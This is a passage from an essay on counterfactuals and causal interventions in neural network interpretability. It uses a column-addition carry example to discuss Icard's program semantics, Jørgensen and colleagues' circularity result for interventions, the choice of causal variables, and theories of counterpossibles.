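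*From Programs to Causal Models* (Icard, 2017) defines conditioning and intervention as ways of turning one program into another. Conditioning takes a program and a check, and returns a program that behaves like the runs of the original that pass the check. It is defined only when the check has a nonzero probability of passing. One simple way to build the conditioned program is to rerun the original until a run passes. With the input 27 + 64 and the check "Carry is 0", the conditioned program would run forever. Intervention adds instructions to the original program's code that set the chosen value at the start and block any later changes to it. With Carry set to 0, the resulting program stops and outputs 81.

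The two operations can work together when a program involves chance. In Icard's example, a tortoise starts at position 1 and advances one step per tick. A hare starts at 0 and on each tick has a one in four chance of jumping between 1 and 7 steps. In one run the hare jumps 1 step, rests, then jumps 3 and draws level at position 4. To find out whether it would have drawn level without the first jump, we condition on the observed run, which fixes the random draws. We then keep the hare at 0 on the first tick and replay the race with the same draws. The hare reaches 3, one step short of the tortoise. Researchers could do the same with a chatbot by keeping the random draws that picked its words and changing one activation. The adding network involves no chance, so once it has its input there is nothing left to condition on.

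### Why there is exactly one answer

The model is guaranteed to give a single output because it is acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. We can therefore list the variables so that each one comes after all the variables its rule uses. The first variable depends on nothing, so its rule is a constant and gives it one value. Each later variable's rule uses only variables earlier in the list, so once those have values, the rule gives one value too, and we can continue this way until every variable has a value.

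Replacing a rule with a constant removes some dependencies and adds none, so the old list still works, and the same argument shows that the altered model has exactly one solution. We also need every rule to return a value for any input it receives. Leading's rule does, because it can add either 0 or 1 to 2 + 6.

The argument fails if variables depend on each other in a loop. If X copies Y and Y copies X, both could be 0 or both could be 1. If X copies Y while Y takes the opposite value to X, no values satisfy both rules. A forward run has no such loops. A language model feeds each word of its answer back in, but the activations for the next word are new variables, so the dependence still runs in one direction.

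A researcher can also carry out the replacement on a real computer and read the result. On the closest-worlds account, somebody has to say which worlds are closest before a counterfactual has a truth value. With an intervention, running the model determines the answer, which is sometimes one that nobody would have stipulated. For example, when Feucht and colleagues moved activations from questions about months into ordinary sums, the model sometimes answered 114 where the hypothesis predicted 14.

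All the arithmetic in the altered run is correct. The network adds 2, 6 and 0 and gets 8. If 7 + 4 were at most 9, then subtracting 7 from both sides would make 4 at most 2. Overwriting the carry has no such consequence, because any part of the network that compares 4 with 2 works as before.

### The logic of conditionals about programs

The idea of reading conditionals off a network in this way predates modern deep learning. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, credit Balkenius and Gärdenfors with doing so in 1991 by "clamping" a node to a value. Chater and Oaksford (2013), in *Programs as Causal Models*, argued that the counterfactuals a program supports can reveal the nature of mental representations.

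Ibeling and Icard work out the logic for programs in general. They write [α]β for "if α were true, β would be true". Here α is a list of settings joined by "and", such as "Carry is 0 and Units is 1", while β may also contain "or" and "not". The conditional is true if β holds at the end of every halting run of the altered program.

Under this definition, some counterfactuals are still vacuously true. If the altered program loops forever, it has no halting runs, so every conclusion counts as true, including a contradiction. Two axioms describe better-behaved programs. If a program is deterministic, at least one of [α]β and [α]not-β is true. If it always halts, at most one of them is true, which rules out vacuous truth. A forward run is deterministic and stops after a fixed number of steps, so both axioms hold. For column addition, "If Carry were 0, the answer would be 81" is true, and the same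 sentence with 91 or 6 is false. The closest-worlds account could not separate those three answers when the supposition was about 7 + 4 itself.

Few other laws hold for all programs, because a program can behave differently when someone intervenes on it. To prove that their axioms are complete, Ibeling and Icard construct programs that try to flip each variable, check which ones fail to change, and then produce the result the conditionals require. A network cannot run this test during a forward pass, since it computes each activation only once.

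One casualty is a principle called Composition. It holds that if A would bring about both B and C, then A and B together would bring about C. Closest-worlds theories and ordinary causal models both accept it. Icard's counterexample concerns two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each help Alf in an emergency, but only if the other is not already helping. The program starts with nobody helping and goes through these steps:

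1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not helping, Bea decides to help.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not helping, Cam decides to help.
3. Each neighbour who has decided to help does so.

If we set only "Alf is in trouble", both neighbours end up helping. If we also set "Bea is helping", that variable is already on at step 2, so Cam never decides to help. Composition fails because Bea's variable is normally off at step 2 and on at the end, but setting it keeps it on throughout.

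This can't happen within a single forward run, because each activation has only one value and overwriting it with the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. But the example matters for networks that reuse the same slots at each step, as the small binary adders did when they passed a carry from column to column. In 57 + 68, the units and tens columns both produce a carry, and the correct answer is 125. If we set the carry to 0 only after the units column, the tens digits still add up to 11 and the answer is 115. If we hold it at 0 throughout, as Icard's definition does, the answer is 15. "If there had been no carry" could describe either experiment, so a prediction has to specify the column.

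### Suppositions with "or" and "not"

The restriction on α excludes many suppositions that people make in ordinary language. One example is "if Carry had been 0 or Units had been 2", which could mean any of three interventions on 27 + 64. Setting Carry to 0 gives 81, setting Units to 2 gives 92, and doing both gives 82. Negation is ambiguous in the same way when a variable has more than two values. If a network stores the whole sum of the units digits, 11, instead of a carry, then "if the stored sum had not been 11" could mean writing in 9, 12 or 15, which would give 89, 92 and 95. An interchange intervention avoids this ambiguity by copying a definite value from the source run.

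Pearl thinks the theory is right to give no answer in such cases. After a bad meal, a diner says, "We should have asked the taxi driver to take us to either of the other two restaurants." Drivers normally take 80% of customers to the bad restaurant and 10% to each of the others, so conditioning on "one of the other two" makes them equally likely. But suppose that a tenth of the drivers always go to the third restaurant, and the rest go to the bad one eight times in nine and to the second once in nine. The overall percentages are the same, but if asked to avoid the bad restaurant, every driver in the larger group would go to the second, making it 90% likely. The percentages alone therefore don't determine which restaurant the driver would have chosen if the diner had asked.

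Others have tried to extend the language to cover complex suppositions. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, counts a conditional with a complex supposition as true if its conclusion holds under every intervention that would make the supposition true. For "Carry is 0 or Units is 2", those are the three interventions above, so "the answer would not have been 91" is true and "the answer would have been 81" is false. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, instead give such conditionals a probability, weighting each altered model according to its distance from the original.

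Briggs found that the richer language also breaks two other familiar principles. One is that logically equivalent suppositions are interchangeable. "Carry is 0" is equivalent to "Carry is 0 and Units is 1, or Carry is 0 and Units is not 1". But the longer supposition also covers interventions that change Units to 2, which make the answer 82. So "the answer would be 81" is true under the shorter supposition but not under the longer one.

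The other is modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer C from A and "if A, then C". It fails when C is itself a conditional. Briggs's example involves a captain, a soldier and a prisoner, but the adding algorithm shows the same thing. With the input 27 + 64:

- If Carry were 1, then if the second number were 62, the answer would be 99.
- Carry is 1.
- If the second number were 62, the answer would be 99.

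The first statement is true because setting Carry to 1 disconnects it from the digits. Carry stays at 1 when 64 becomes 62, so Leading and Units are both 9. The second statement is also true, but the third is false, since 27 + 62 is 89. Setting a variable to the value it already has still replaces its rule, and this makes a difference once something else changes. That is a problem for a theory of the English word "if", but an experimenter just has to keep track of which rules are still in place. In *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds*, Stern (2021) looks for an alternative to the closest-worlds reading that can accommodate the result.

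Some evidence suggests that ordinary speakers also distinguish equivalent suppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes an experiment by Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion about a light that is on only when two switches are in the same position. Both switches are up. People readily accept "if switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off", but are much less willing to accept "if switch A and switch B weren't both up, the light would be off". This counts against both free substitution and Briggs's rule. Under Briggs's rule, both suppositions include the case where both switches are down and the light is on, so both conditionals should be false.

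This does not affect interchange interventions, because they always insert a definite value, but it limits what researchers can conclude from them. The supposition that 7 + 4 does not exceed 9 is a negation, and choosing a single intervention to represent it adds information that the supposition lacks.

### Whether an activation could have had another value

A sceptic may object that the approach only hides the impossible supposition. Suppose the activation under test is 3.7 when the network processes 27 + 64. The weights and inputs are particular numbers, and the activation is what we get by multiplying and adding them in a certain order. "The result is 3.7" is therefore a truth of arithmetic, like "7 + 4 = 11". The supposition that the result is −0.2 is mathematically impossible, and on the standard account every conclusion follows from it.

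The objection is right that the formula couldn't have a different result, but an intervention only requires a location in a computer's memory to hold −0.2 at a certain moment, which is physically possible. The closest worlds where this happens have the same arithmetic and weights as ours, plus a small interference such as a researcher's extra line of code. Pearl notes that Lewis called this kind of minimal departure a "little miracle". So even someone who accepts that all counterpossibles are vacuously true can treat "if that location had held −0.2, the computer would have displayed 81" as an ordinary counterfactual that might be false.

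A different reply does without counterfactuals. Let A(b) be the activation's value on the base input b, and let g be the part of the program that runs afterwards. It takes the activation's value together with whatever else it needs from the input. In an ordinary run the output is

N(b) = g(A(b), b)

and after an intervention that inserts the value c, it is

N_{A ← c}(b) = g(c, b)

Both lines are plain mathematics. The program never passes c and b to g together in an ordinary run on b, but g still has a definite value for that pair. For example, Leading's rule receives 2, 6 and 1 on 27 + 64, but it also has a value for 2, 6 and 0, which it receives on the ordinary sum 21 + 64. Because the original program contains the component that the intervention tests, the result gives information about the original as well as the altered version.

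This reply works only if we are talking about a program with steps. A mathematical function only pairs inputs with outputs, so it has no carry to replace. Column addition and a table of memorised answers compute the same function, even though only column addition uses a carry. Geiger and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that recursive functions, a purely mathematical way of describing what is computable, are not computational models in the sense they need.

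The two replies give different results when a program runs in more than one place. In the Prisoner's Dilemma between exact copies, overwriting the memory of one computer leaves the other copy unchanged. One player can then cooperate while its duplicate defects, which is the combination that Soares and Fallenstein wanted to exclude. Replacing the rule in the program and running the new version on both computers would change both players. Researchers who experiment on a single network never have to choose between these interventions, but anyone developing a theory of what follows if an algorithm returns something else does, and being able to overwrite memory doesn't help them choose.

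Both replies also lose something by replacing "7 + 4 was below 10" with "the carry variable held 0", which means something different. After the intervention, the network still has a 7 and a 4 in its input, and it still writes 1 in the units column, which is the right digit only because their sum is 11. If 7 + 4 had somehow been 9, a column adder would presumably have written 9 in that column and answered 89, not the 81 predicted for the intervention on the carry.

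Some philosophers recommend a similar exchange for counterpossibles in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kocurek and Jerzak argue that when someone uses a conditional with an impossible supposition to say something substantial, its words have shifted in meaning so that the supposition expresses a possibility. On that approach, someone who points at a circuit diagram and says "if 7 + 4 had not exceeded 9" may well mean that the carry wire was off, but this doesn't help us understand the sentence about numbers when it is taken literally.

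Defenders of the view can answer that researchers rarely need the literal sentence. Researchers can change the digits to see whether an activation responds to carries, and overwrite the activation to see how the network uses it. Both experiments use possible suppositions, and together they show most of what anyone would want to know about how the network adds.

However, neither changing the digits nor overwriting the activation shows whether the network meets Nozick's sensitivity condition, which concerns what the network would have registered if 7 + 4 had not exceeded 9. Changing the digits only switches to a fact about a different sum. Overwriting the activation directly changes what the network registers, so it tests only what happens afterwards. If the activation holds "no carry" in the altered run, that is because a researcher put that value there.

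## The view that the difficulty moves to the choice of variables and interventions

Suppose an adding network stores the sum of the units digits and uses it to compute both the carry and the units digit of the answer. For 27 + 64, the stored number is 11. To find out what the network would answer if Carry were 0, a researcher has to replace the 11 with a number from 0 to 9. All ten numbers set Carry to 0, but each gives a different answer: 0 gives 80, 3 gives 83 and 9 gives 89.

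In the column-addition algorithm, setting Carry to 0 has exactly one result, because Carry and Units have separate rules. In this network, it has one result only after someone decides which activations make up Carry and what counts as setting them. This suggests that the original difficulty has moved into that decision. Someone who sets Carry to 0 in this network has to say what happens to the written digit, much as someone who supposes that 7 + 4 is at most 9 has to say how much of the rest of arithmetic changes. The question about the network is easier because every answer describes something possible, but the network's code doesn't determine the answer.

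Geiger and colleagues treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation in which a computational model identifies the relevant causal structure. The researcher has to supply that model, which *MIB* describes as a hypothesis about the network. A forum post, *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective*, argues that variables must be defined before causal inference begins and that no formal method can validate the definitions. In an example it takes from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, the question "Does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how people would become obese or stop being obese, and over what period, because each version is a different causal question. The post argues that the claim that some component of a language model makes it truthful is underspecified in the same way.

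### One variable and many ways to set it

A standard example of the problem is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) work through it with stylised numbers in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*. LDL and HDL vary independently around 0, each with a variance of 1, and a heart disease score averages 2 × LDL − HDL. Raising total cholesterol by 1 raises the score by 2 if the increase is all in LDL, but lowers it by 1 if the increase is all in HDL. Without intervention, people with one extra unit of total cholesterol have a score 0.5 higher on average, so a model in which each unit adds 0.5 fits the observations perfectly. That model correctly predicts the effect of an intervention that splits the extra unit equally between LDL and HDL, but is wrong for any other split.

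Even the direction of causation can depend on how we intervene. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) describes a system of four quantities in which X1 influences Y1 and Y2 influences X2. Raising the average of X1 and X2 by a given amount changes the average of Y1 and Y2 if we do it through X1, but not if we do it through X2. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) traces such cases to a one-way relation between levels. The exact firing times of a group of neurons determine whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but the presence of the rhythm does not determine the firing times.

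*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) identifies a further choice in how to intervene on a total. The intervention may cut the components off from their own causes, or it may only make them add up to the required total while they still respond to those causes. Both are possible with the stored sum in the adding network. Replacing the sum with a constant 9 sets Carry to 0 and cuts the sum off from the digits. Deleting the sum's tens digit, so that 11 becomes 1 and 13 becomes 3, also sets Carry to 0, but the stored number still varies with the digits. With this second method, the network answers 81 to 27 + 64, as the column-addition algorithm predicts. So the same network passes or fails the test for a carry variable depending on how the researcher sets the carry.

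Several authors respond by making the choice explicit. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to state how each high-level intervention is carried out at the low level, for example by listing the diets doctors will use to change total cholesterol. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) picks a matching low-level state at random. In an interchange intervention, the source input determines the state. For example, 18 + 11 supplies a 9, and 21 + 12 supplies a 3.

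One could instead require that the choice make no difference. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) holds that grouping low-level variables makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowable interventions. This is a good but incomplete reply, because the condition depends on which interventions are allowable. A researcher who copied sums from several sources would notice that 9 and 3 have different effects, and would conclude that "Carry" describes the activation poorly. If the researcher allowed only the deletion of the tens digit, the activation would meet the condition.

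### Actions in the world and interventions in a model

Jørgensen and colleagues think the problem starts with using one word for two things, and they illustrate this with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and wants to know which causes the other. Both have mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. Sofia is sure that A causes B and suggests that he intervene to set B to 5. If she is right, B will always be 5 and A's distribution will not change.

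Omar does something, and now A averages 2 and B averages 0, with variances of 4 and 7. Sofia says that B should be 5 every time. He tries something else, and now B is always 5 but A is always 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. After his last attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says her prediction was correct.

She accepted an action as the intervention she had asked for only when the result matched her prediction. Someone who thinks that B causes A could do the same. Their model fits Omar's original measurements just as well, and it implies that when he sets B to 5, A will average 2.5 with a variance of 0.5. They would reject Omar's last attempt, saying he must have interfered with A, and would tell him to keep trying until A averaged 2.5.

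Sofia's prediction could mean that A will have its usual distribution after any action that makes B equal to 5. She evidently doesn't believe this, since Omar made B equal to 5 and fixed A at 1. Or it could mean that A will have its usual distribution after any action that makes B equal to 5 and leaves A's distribution alone. This second claim is true whatever the direction of causation, so it can't help Omar decide.

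To describe the problem in general, Jørgensen and colleagues separate actions from interventions. An action is something a person does in the world, and it results in some distribution of the measured quantities. An intervention is an operation on a model. An interpretation connects the two by stating, for each action, which of the model's interventions it counts as. It may count as one, several or none. A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct whenever an action counts as one of its interventions. (Their models have rules that give probabilities instead of single values, but they expect the same points to hold for models with deterministic rules.)

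The most natural interpretation applies the model's own definition of an intervention to the world. An action counts as an intervention on certain variables if it meets three conditions:

- those variables depend on their causes in the way the intervention specifies;
- every other variable depends on its causes in the way the model's original rules specify;
- the action creates no dependencies that are missing from the model's graph, the diagram of which variables depend on which.

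Together, these conditions require the action to produce exactly the distribution that the model predicts, even though each condition sounds like ordinary scientific care. An action that contradicts the prediction therefore never counts as the intervention. Every model that fits the original observations is then valid, including both "A causes B" and "B causes A", and no experiment can distinguish between them. Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular.

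Distributed alignment search comes close to Sofia's practice, because agreement with the algorithm's prediction helps determine what counts as setting the variable. It is not fully circular, because the search allows only rotations and a single rotation has to work for every pair of inputs, including new ones. A search under these limits can fail, as it did for the algorithm that stores the first object in the two-pairs task. We would learn very little from a search without limits because, as the post on subjective variables notes, an unrestricted alignment map can match any network to any algorithm.

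### Why the obvious requirements lead back to the circle

A better interpretation might avoid the circle, so Jørgensen and colleagues list what one would want from it:

- **D0.** An action that counts as an intervention gives the chosen variables the behaviour that the intervention specifies.
- **D1.** If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
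- **D2.** An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model covers.
- **D4.** An action that creates dependencies missing from the model's graph does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation satisfying D1 to D4 is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the measured quantities. D0 then follows for those actions.

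Omar's second attempt, in which he fixed A at 1 and B at 5, illustrates the proof. Suppose his action counts as setting B alone to 5. The result would then refute Sofia's model, because A lost its usual distribution. But her model also allows an intervention that sets A to 1 and B to 5 together, and for that intervention it predicts exactly what Omar saw. By D1, his action counts as this joint intervention. By D3, it also still counts as setting B alone, because adding the joint intervention to the list does not change that. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for both interventions. It does not, so his action never counted as setting B alone, and the result does not refute Sofia's model.

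The same argument applies to any action. D4 guarantees that the action's results fit the model's graph, and for any results that fit the graph, some intervention in the model predicts them exactly, though it may replace every rule at once. If the action also counts as a different intervention, D1, D2 and D3 together imply that the two interventions predict the same results. An action can therefore count only as interventions that correctly predict its results.

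Under the theorem, an experimenter can still refute a model, but only by giving up at least one of D1 to D4. The paper suggests that scientists already do this through protocols and background knowledge that limit what counts as carrying out an intervention. It questions whether such agreement exists for less familiar variables. For example, developers might try to make a language model more honest through human feedback or training on written principles, and there is no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

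### What it costs to make a model refutable

One solution is to give up D1 by recognising only perfect interventions, which completely remove a variable's dependence on its causes. Imperfect interventions change that dependence without removing it. Under this interpretation, a variable that the intervention leaves alone must still depend on its causes, if it has any, but not necessarily in the way the model specifies, so the model can be wrong.

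In the cholesterol example, an action that raises average LDL by 1 counts as raising total cholesterol by 1, because heart disease still depends on the total. The model predicts that the score will rise by 0.5, but it rises by 2, so the experiment refutes the model. On the circular interpretation, the same action would count as changing both total cholesterol and the way heart disease depends on it, so the result would not refute the model.

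Omar's first attempt, which Sofia dismissed, also becomes evidence against her model. It changed A and left B dependent on A, so it counts as an intervention on A alone. Her model implies that B should average 2 when A does, but Omar found that B averaged 0. She could defend the model by saying that his action also changed how B responds to A. The action behaved exactly like an imperfect intervention of that kind, so D1 would require us to accept her defence. If we give up D1, we reject that defence even when it may be true.

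The other option keeps D1 and gives up D2. An action counts as setting a variable if the variable ends up as specified and would not have done so under its ordinary rule, whatever else the action changed. Omar's second attempt then counts as setting B to 5, as setting A to 1 and as doing both. The first description is enough to refute Sofia's model, but it also refutes the model in which B causes A. This interpretation suits settings in which every available action affects only one variable, because an action that affects two at once can refute a model that describes the system well.

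It also misreads ordinary conditionals. If a prediction about setting B to 5 covers every action that makes B equal to 5, it covers those that also make A equal to 0, and Sofia's prediction that A will vary as usual is false of those actions. Stalnaker and Lewis used arguments of this type to show that a counterfactual does not cover every world in which its supposition holds, and they limited it to the closest such worlds.

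Jørgensen and colleagues construct a similar interpretation, in which only the simplest action that achieves a setting counts as the intervention. This requires a measure of simplicity, and they show that the choice of measure can determine whether a model is correct. In their example, a person stands in front of six positions, with positions 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. Positions 1, 3 and 5 carry a reward of +1, and positions 2, 4 and 6 carry −1. In a model that records only left or right, going left gives +1 two times in three. This is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose among the three positions at random. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the person always goes to position 2, which is closest, and gets −1.

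The stored sum in the adding network raises the same question. Replacing 11 with the closest number that gives no carry, 9, makes the answer 89. Replacing it with a random number from 0 to 9 makes every answer from 80 to 89 equally likely, and deleting its tens digit makes the answer 81. Each rule is a reasonable way to define the smallest change that removes the carry.

Pearl maintains that the structural theory of counterfactuals doesn't need similarity between worlds, because it relies on the mechanisms that produce them. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that this confuses the operation on the model with the action in the world. The mechanisms determine the result once someone has fixed which action carries out an intervention, but choosing that action can require the judgments of similarity that Pearl wanted to avoid. Pearl and David Galles once proposed measuring the distance between worlds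 by counting how many of the model's rules an action replaces. Jørgensen and colleagues object that this would bring back the circular interpretation, since the model under test would determine which actions may be used to test it.

### Where the regress stops

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction rests on an infinite regress unless somebody supplies an interpretation at some level. Causal abstraction seems to offer a way to choose the action because it translates low-level interventions into high-level ones. An action counts as setting Carry if it counts as one of the low-level interventions that translate into setting Carry. They object that we then need to know when an action counts as that low-level intervention. If we need a still more detailed model to decide, the same question arises about that model.

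They also grant that the regress may stop in exceptional cases, and they give the neural network as an example. Engineers build a network to carry out a particular causal model, and its design fixes which activations depend on which. At that level, they accept the circular interpretation as harmless. Other models of the network would also pass the circular test, but we have an independent reason to prefer the one the engineers implemented.

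Overwriting a named memory location seems to be a fully specified intervention. *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* questions in a footnote whether a deterministic network is a proper causal model, since such models require external noise. But the input can serve as that noise, as it does in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), and a researcher can vary it at will.

The regress could continue below the activations, because even a bit in memory is a high-level variable, which many slightly different electrical charges can set to 1. Chip designers make sure that all of these charges have the same effect on later computation. There is no such guarantee for total cholesterol or for the stored sum in the adding network. The regress is harmless wherever every way of setting a variable leads to the same result. Researchers who want to talk about a carry have to establish by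 experiment that this holds for the carry.

Even for a single activation, the memory location determines only which value we change, not what else stays the same. In the network that computes "x1 and x2", raising h1 to 0.60 on the input (0, 1) gave "false" when h2 stayed the same, and "true" when the turned coordinate that records x2 stayed the same instead. So what the network would output if h1 were 0.60 and everything else stayed the same depends on whether we describe its state by h1 and h2 or by h1 and that coordinate.

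Overwriting one memory location indisputably produces "false", but if the variables are h1 and the turned coordinate, it changes both of them. The program's code uses h1 and h2, which is a good reason to choose those variables when studying how the program runs, but a weaker one when studying what the network represents, because training spread x1 and x2 over both activations. To say anything about carries, researchers have to describe what they overwrote as something other than the contents of a location, and that description can be disputed. The forum post similarly warns that a finely targeted intervention need not be a valid one.

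### Two inputs that are always equal

Jørgensen's forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a related problem for a simple, clearly understood system. The system has two inputs, X1 and X2. A variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The system only receives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X1 and X2 are always equal.

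The proposed abstraction is a chain of three variables in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. Pairing Y1 with X1, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5 would describe the system correctly. Jørgensen instead pairs Y1 with X2, the input that does nothing, and checks whether the abstraction still passes.

Without an intervention, both sides give 0 throughout for (0, 0) and 1 throughout for (1, 1). To set Y2 to 1, we set X3 to 1. On the input (0, 0), X2 is 0, X3 is 1 and X5 is 1, which translates to (0, 1, 1). The chain also gives (0, 1, 1). The other settings of Y2 agree too, so the abstraction passes every test even though it has the wrong input as the cause. The mistake can be detected only if the system receives (1, 0), where the output is 1 but the abstraction predicts 0 based on X2.

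Researchers could misunderstand the adding network in the same way if they tested it only on doubles such as 27 + 27. For doubles, there is a carry exactly when the units digit is 5 or more, so a network might compute the carry from the first number alone. The explanation that it used the second number instead would fit the test results equally well.

One commenter replied that networks often learn mechanisms that work only on typical inputs, so explanations limited to those inputs are worth having, but researchers should state the conditions under which they hold. Here the condition would be that X1 equals X2. Jørgensen agreed that adding this condition would make the predictions correct, but denied that it would make the abstraction a good explanation of the mechanism, even for those two inputs. He said such research aims to learn how a system computes its output and to use that knowledge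 to predict what it will do with new inputs. Another commenter pointed out that for any abstraction, one can invent a system that matches it on every tested input but not on a new one. Jørgensen was not surprised by this and said researchers should think harder about the assumptions that would rule out such systems.

Stating the condition is good practice, but Jørgensen is right that it doesn't fix the explanation. "The output copies X2 whenever X1 equals X2" is true and remains true if X1 and X2 are swapped, even though only X1 is connected to the output.

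Another repair, intervening on the inputs as well, looks more promising. Jørgensen's test intervenes only on the variable in the middle of the chain, but we could also run the system on (0, 0) and overwrite X2 alone with 1, its value on (1, 1). The abstraction predicts an output of 1, but the system still gives 0, so the false explanation fails. Jørgensen doubts that the puzzle has an easy fix, and this one has two problems. It puts the system into a state that no permitted input produces, and some researchers would not accept its behavior there as evidence about its normal operation. It also assumes that X1 and X2 are separate variables. Jørgensen allows readers to treat the two inputs as a single variable, and then we cannot change X2 without X1. The false explanation passes again, although the system and its inputs have not changed.

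## The view that impossible suppositions can be given a meaning directly

People who argue about how to set a carry variable are no longer asking what the network would have done if 7 + 4 had not exceeded 9. Some philosophers and decision theorists still ask questions of this kind and try to say directly what makes an answer true. They have to show that some answers are false, although none are false on the closest-worlds account, and explain how anyone could tell which.

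### Why every counterpossible might be true after all

Williamson argues in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* that the closest-worlds verdict follows from assumptions that are hard to give up. Whether "if A, then C" is true should depend only on the possible worlds where A is true and on whether C is true in them. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every conditional that begins with A has the same truth value. One of them, "if A, then A", is surely true, so they are all true.

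Such conditionals can still be informative. "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true on this account, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing this conditional, because he would have needed a way to know that the conditional was true.

Williamson's main evidence comes from proofs that suppose something false to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. Every prime would divide p!, so none would divide p! + 1, which would therefore be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so it would also be composite. The proof uses two counterfactuals with the same supposition and opposite conclusions. A theory on which one of them is false because it conflicts with the other wrongly implies that the proof is unsound.

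Williamson explains why many counterpossibles nevertheless sound false by describing a shortcut people use. They suppose A, see whether they would accept C, and carry that judgment over to the whole conditional. Having accepted "if A, then C", they reject "if A, then not C" without looking further. For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false because we remember that the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But an equally valid deduction, which takes longer to find, shows that 290 would be divisible by 3. Since 288 is a multiple of 3, if 289 were one too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1.

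The shortcut would also explain why 81 seems the right answer, and 91 the wrong one, for a column adder without its carry. We drop the carry, reach 81 and stop before deriving anything else from the supposition. Williamson cites experiments in which people treat "if A, then C" and "if A, then not C" as inconsistent. That finding fits his explanation, but people would respond the same way if the two really were inconsistent.

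### Adding impossible worlds

The usual way to make some counterpossibles false is to add impossible worlds to the possible ones. In Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno's version, an impossible world is a set of sentences that need not contain everything that follows from them, so it can contain "7 + 4 is at most 9" without "4 is at most 2". An impossible world is closer to ours if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. Williamson doubts that counting can rank worlds that contain infinitely many sentences.

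Williamson also objects that this view makes the truth of a conditional depend on its wording. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, so "if Hesperus exploded tonight, so would the Moon" should have the same truth value as the same sentence about Phosphorus. Similarly, "7 + 4" and "8 + 3" both refer to 11. If we may substitute one for the other, then supposing that 7 + 4 is at most 9 is the same as supposing that 8 + 3 is. Anyone who wants to alter one sum and leave the other alone has to forbid the substitution. Williamson finds it implausible that "if" should forbid such substitutions only when the supposition is impossible.

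If impossible worlds may break any law of logic, we can hardly reason about what would happen in them. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) addresses this difficulty by separating the worlds that obey classical logic from those that don't, and placing many impossibilities in the first group. For example, gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but a world where it has 50 can still obey classical logic, so we can still reason about whether gold would be a metal there. The stronger of the paper's two systems also requires every supposition to select at least one world, so that no conditional is true merely because there was no world to check.

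This weakens the objection that anyone who supposes a falsehood must let everything follow from it. The language of the system contains no arithmetic, so "7 + 4 is at most 9" would be an unanalysed sentence, which can be true in a world that obeys classical logic. But no world where it is true, read as arithmetic, also obeys the axioms of arithmetic. Without those axioms, the logic does not determine whether 4 still exceeds 2 in these worlds. That depends on the function that selects the relevant worlds, on which Huang and Wen place only a few general conditions.

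### What would follow if an undecidable problem were decidable

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that an established branch of mathematics already relies on false counterpossibles. Relative computability theory compares problems that no algorithm can solve. Jenny's examples are:

- the validity problem: deciding which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid;
- the halting problem: deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a given input;
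- arithmetical truth: deciding which sentences about the whole numbers are true.

To compare unsolvable problems, mathematicians imagine a computer with an "oracle", a device that gives the correct answer to every question about one problem. With an oracle for validity, a program can solve the halting problem, because it can turn any question about halting into a question about validity. It still cannot decide arithmetical truth. Textbooks express these results as counterfactuals. If the validity problem were algorithmically decidable, the halting problem would be too, but arithmetical truth would not.

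No algorithm for validity could exist, so on the standard account it is true both that if there were one, the halting problem would be decidable, and that if there were one, arithmetical truth would be decidable. Every undecidable problem would then reduce to every other, and the field that compares them would have nothing to study. Jenny recommends what he calls philosophical humility, which means that philosophers shouldn't adopt a theory on which a phenomenon studied by an established discipline does not exist.

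A defender of the standard account could reply that mathematicians mean something possible. Jenny considers seven such readings. One replaces the impossible algorithm with a machine that does its first step in a minute, its second in half a minute, and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two minutes. The machine may be physically impossible, but it involves no contradiction, and it could solve the validity problem. However, it could also solve certain pairs of problems neither of which reduces to the other. If the laws of nature allowed it to solve one, they would allow it to solve the other, so this reading gives the wrong result.

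Another reading takes the counterfactuals to mean that the supposition cannot hold without the conclusion. Statements of that kind stay true when we add to the supposition. But "if validity were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable and arithmetical truth would not" becomes false when we add "and arithmetical truth were decidable" to its supposition.

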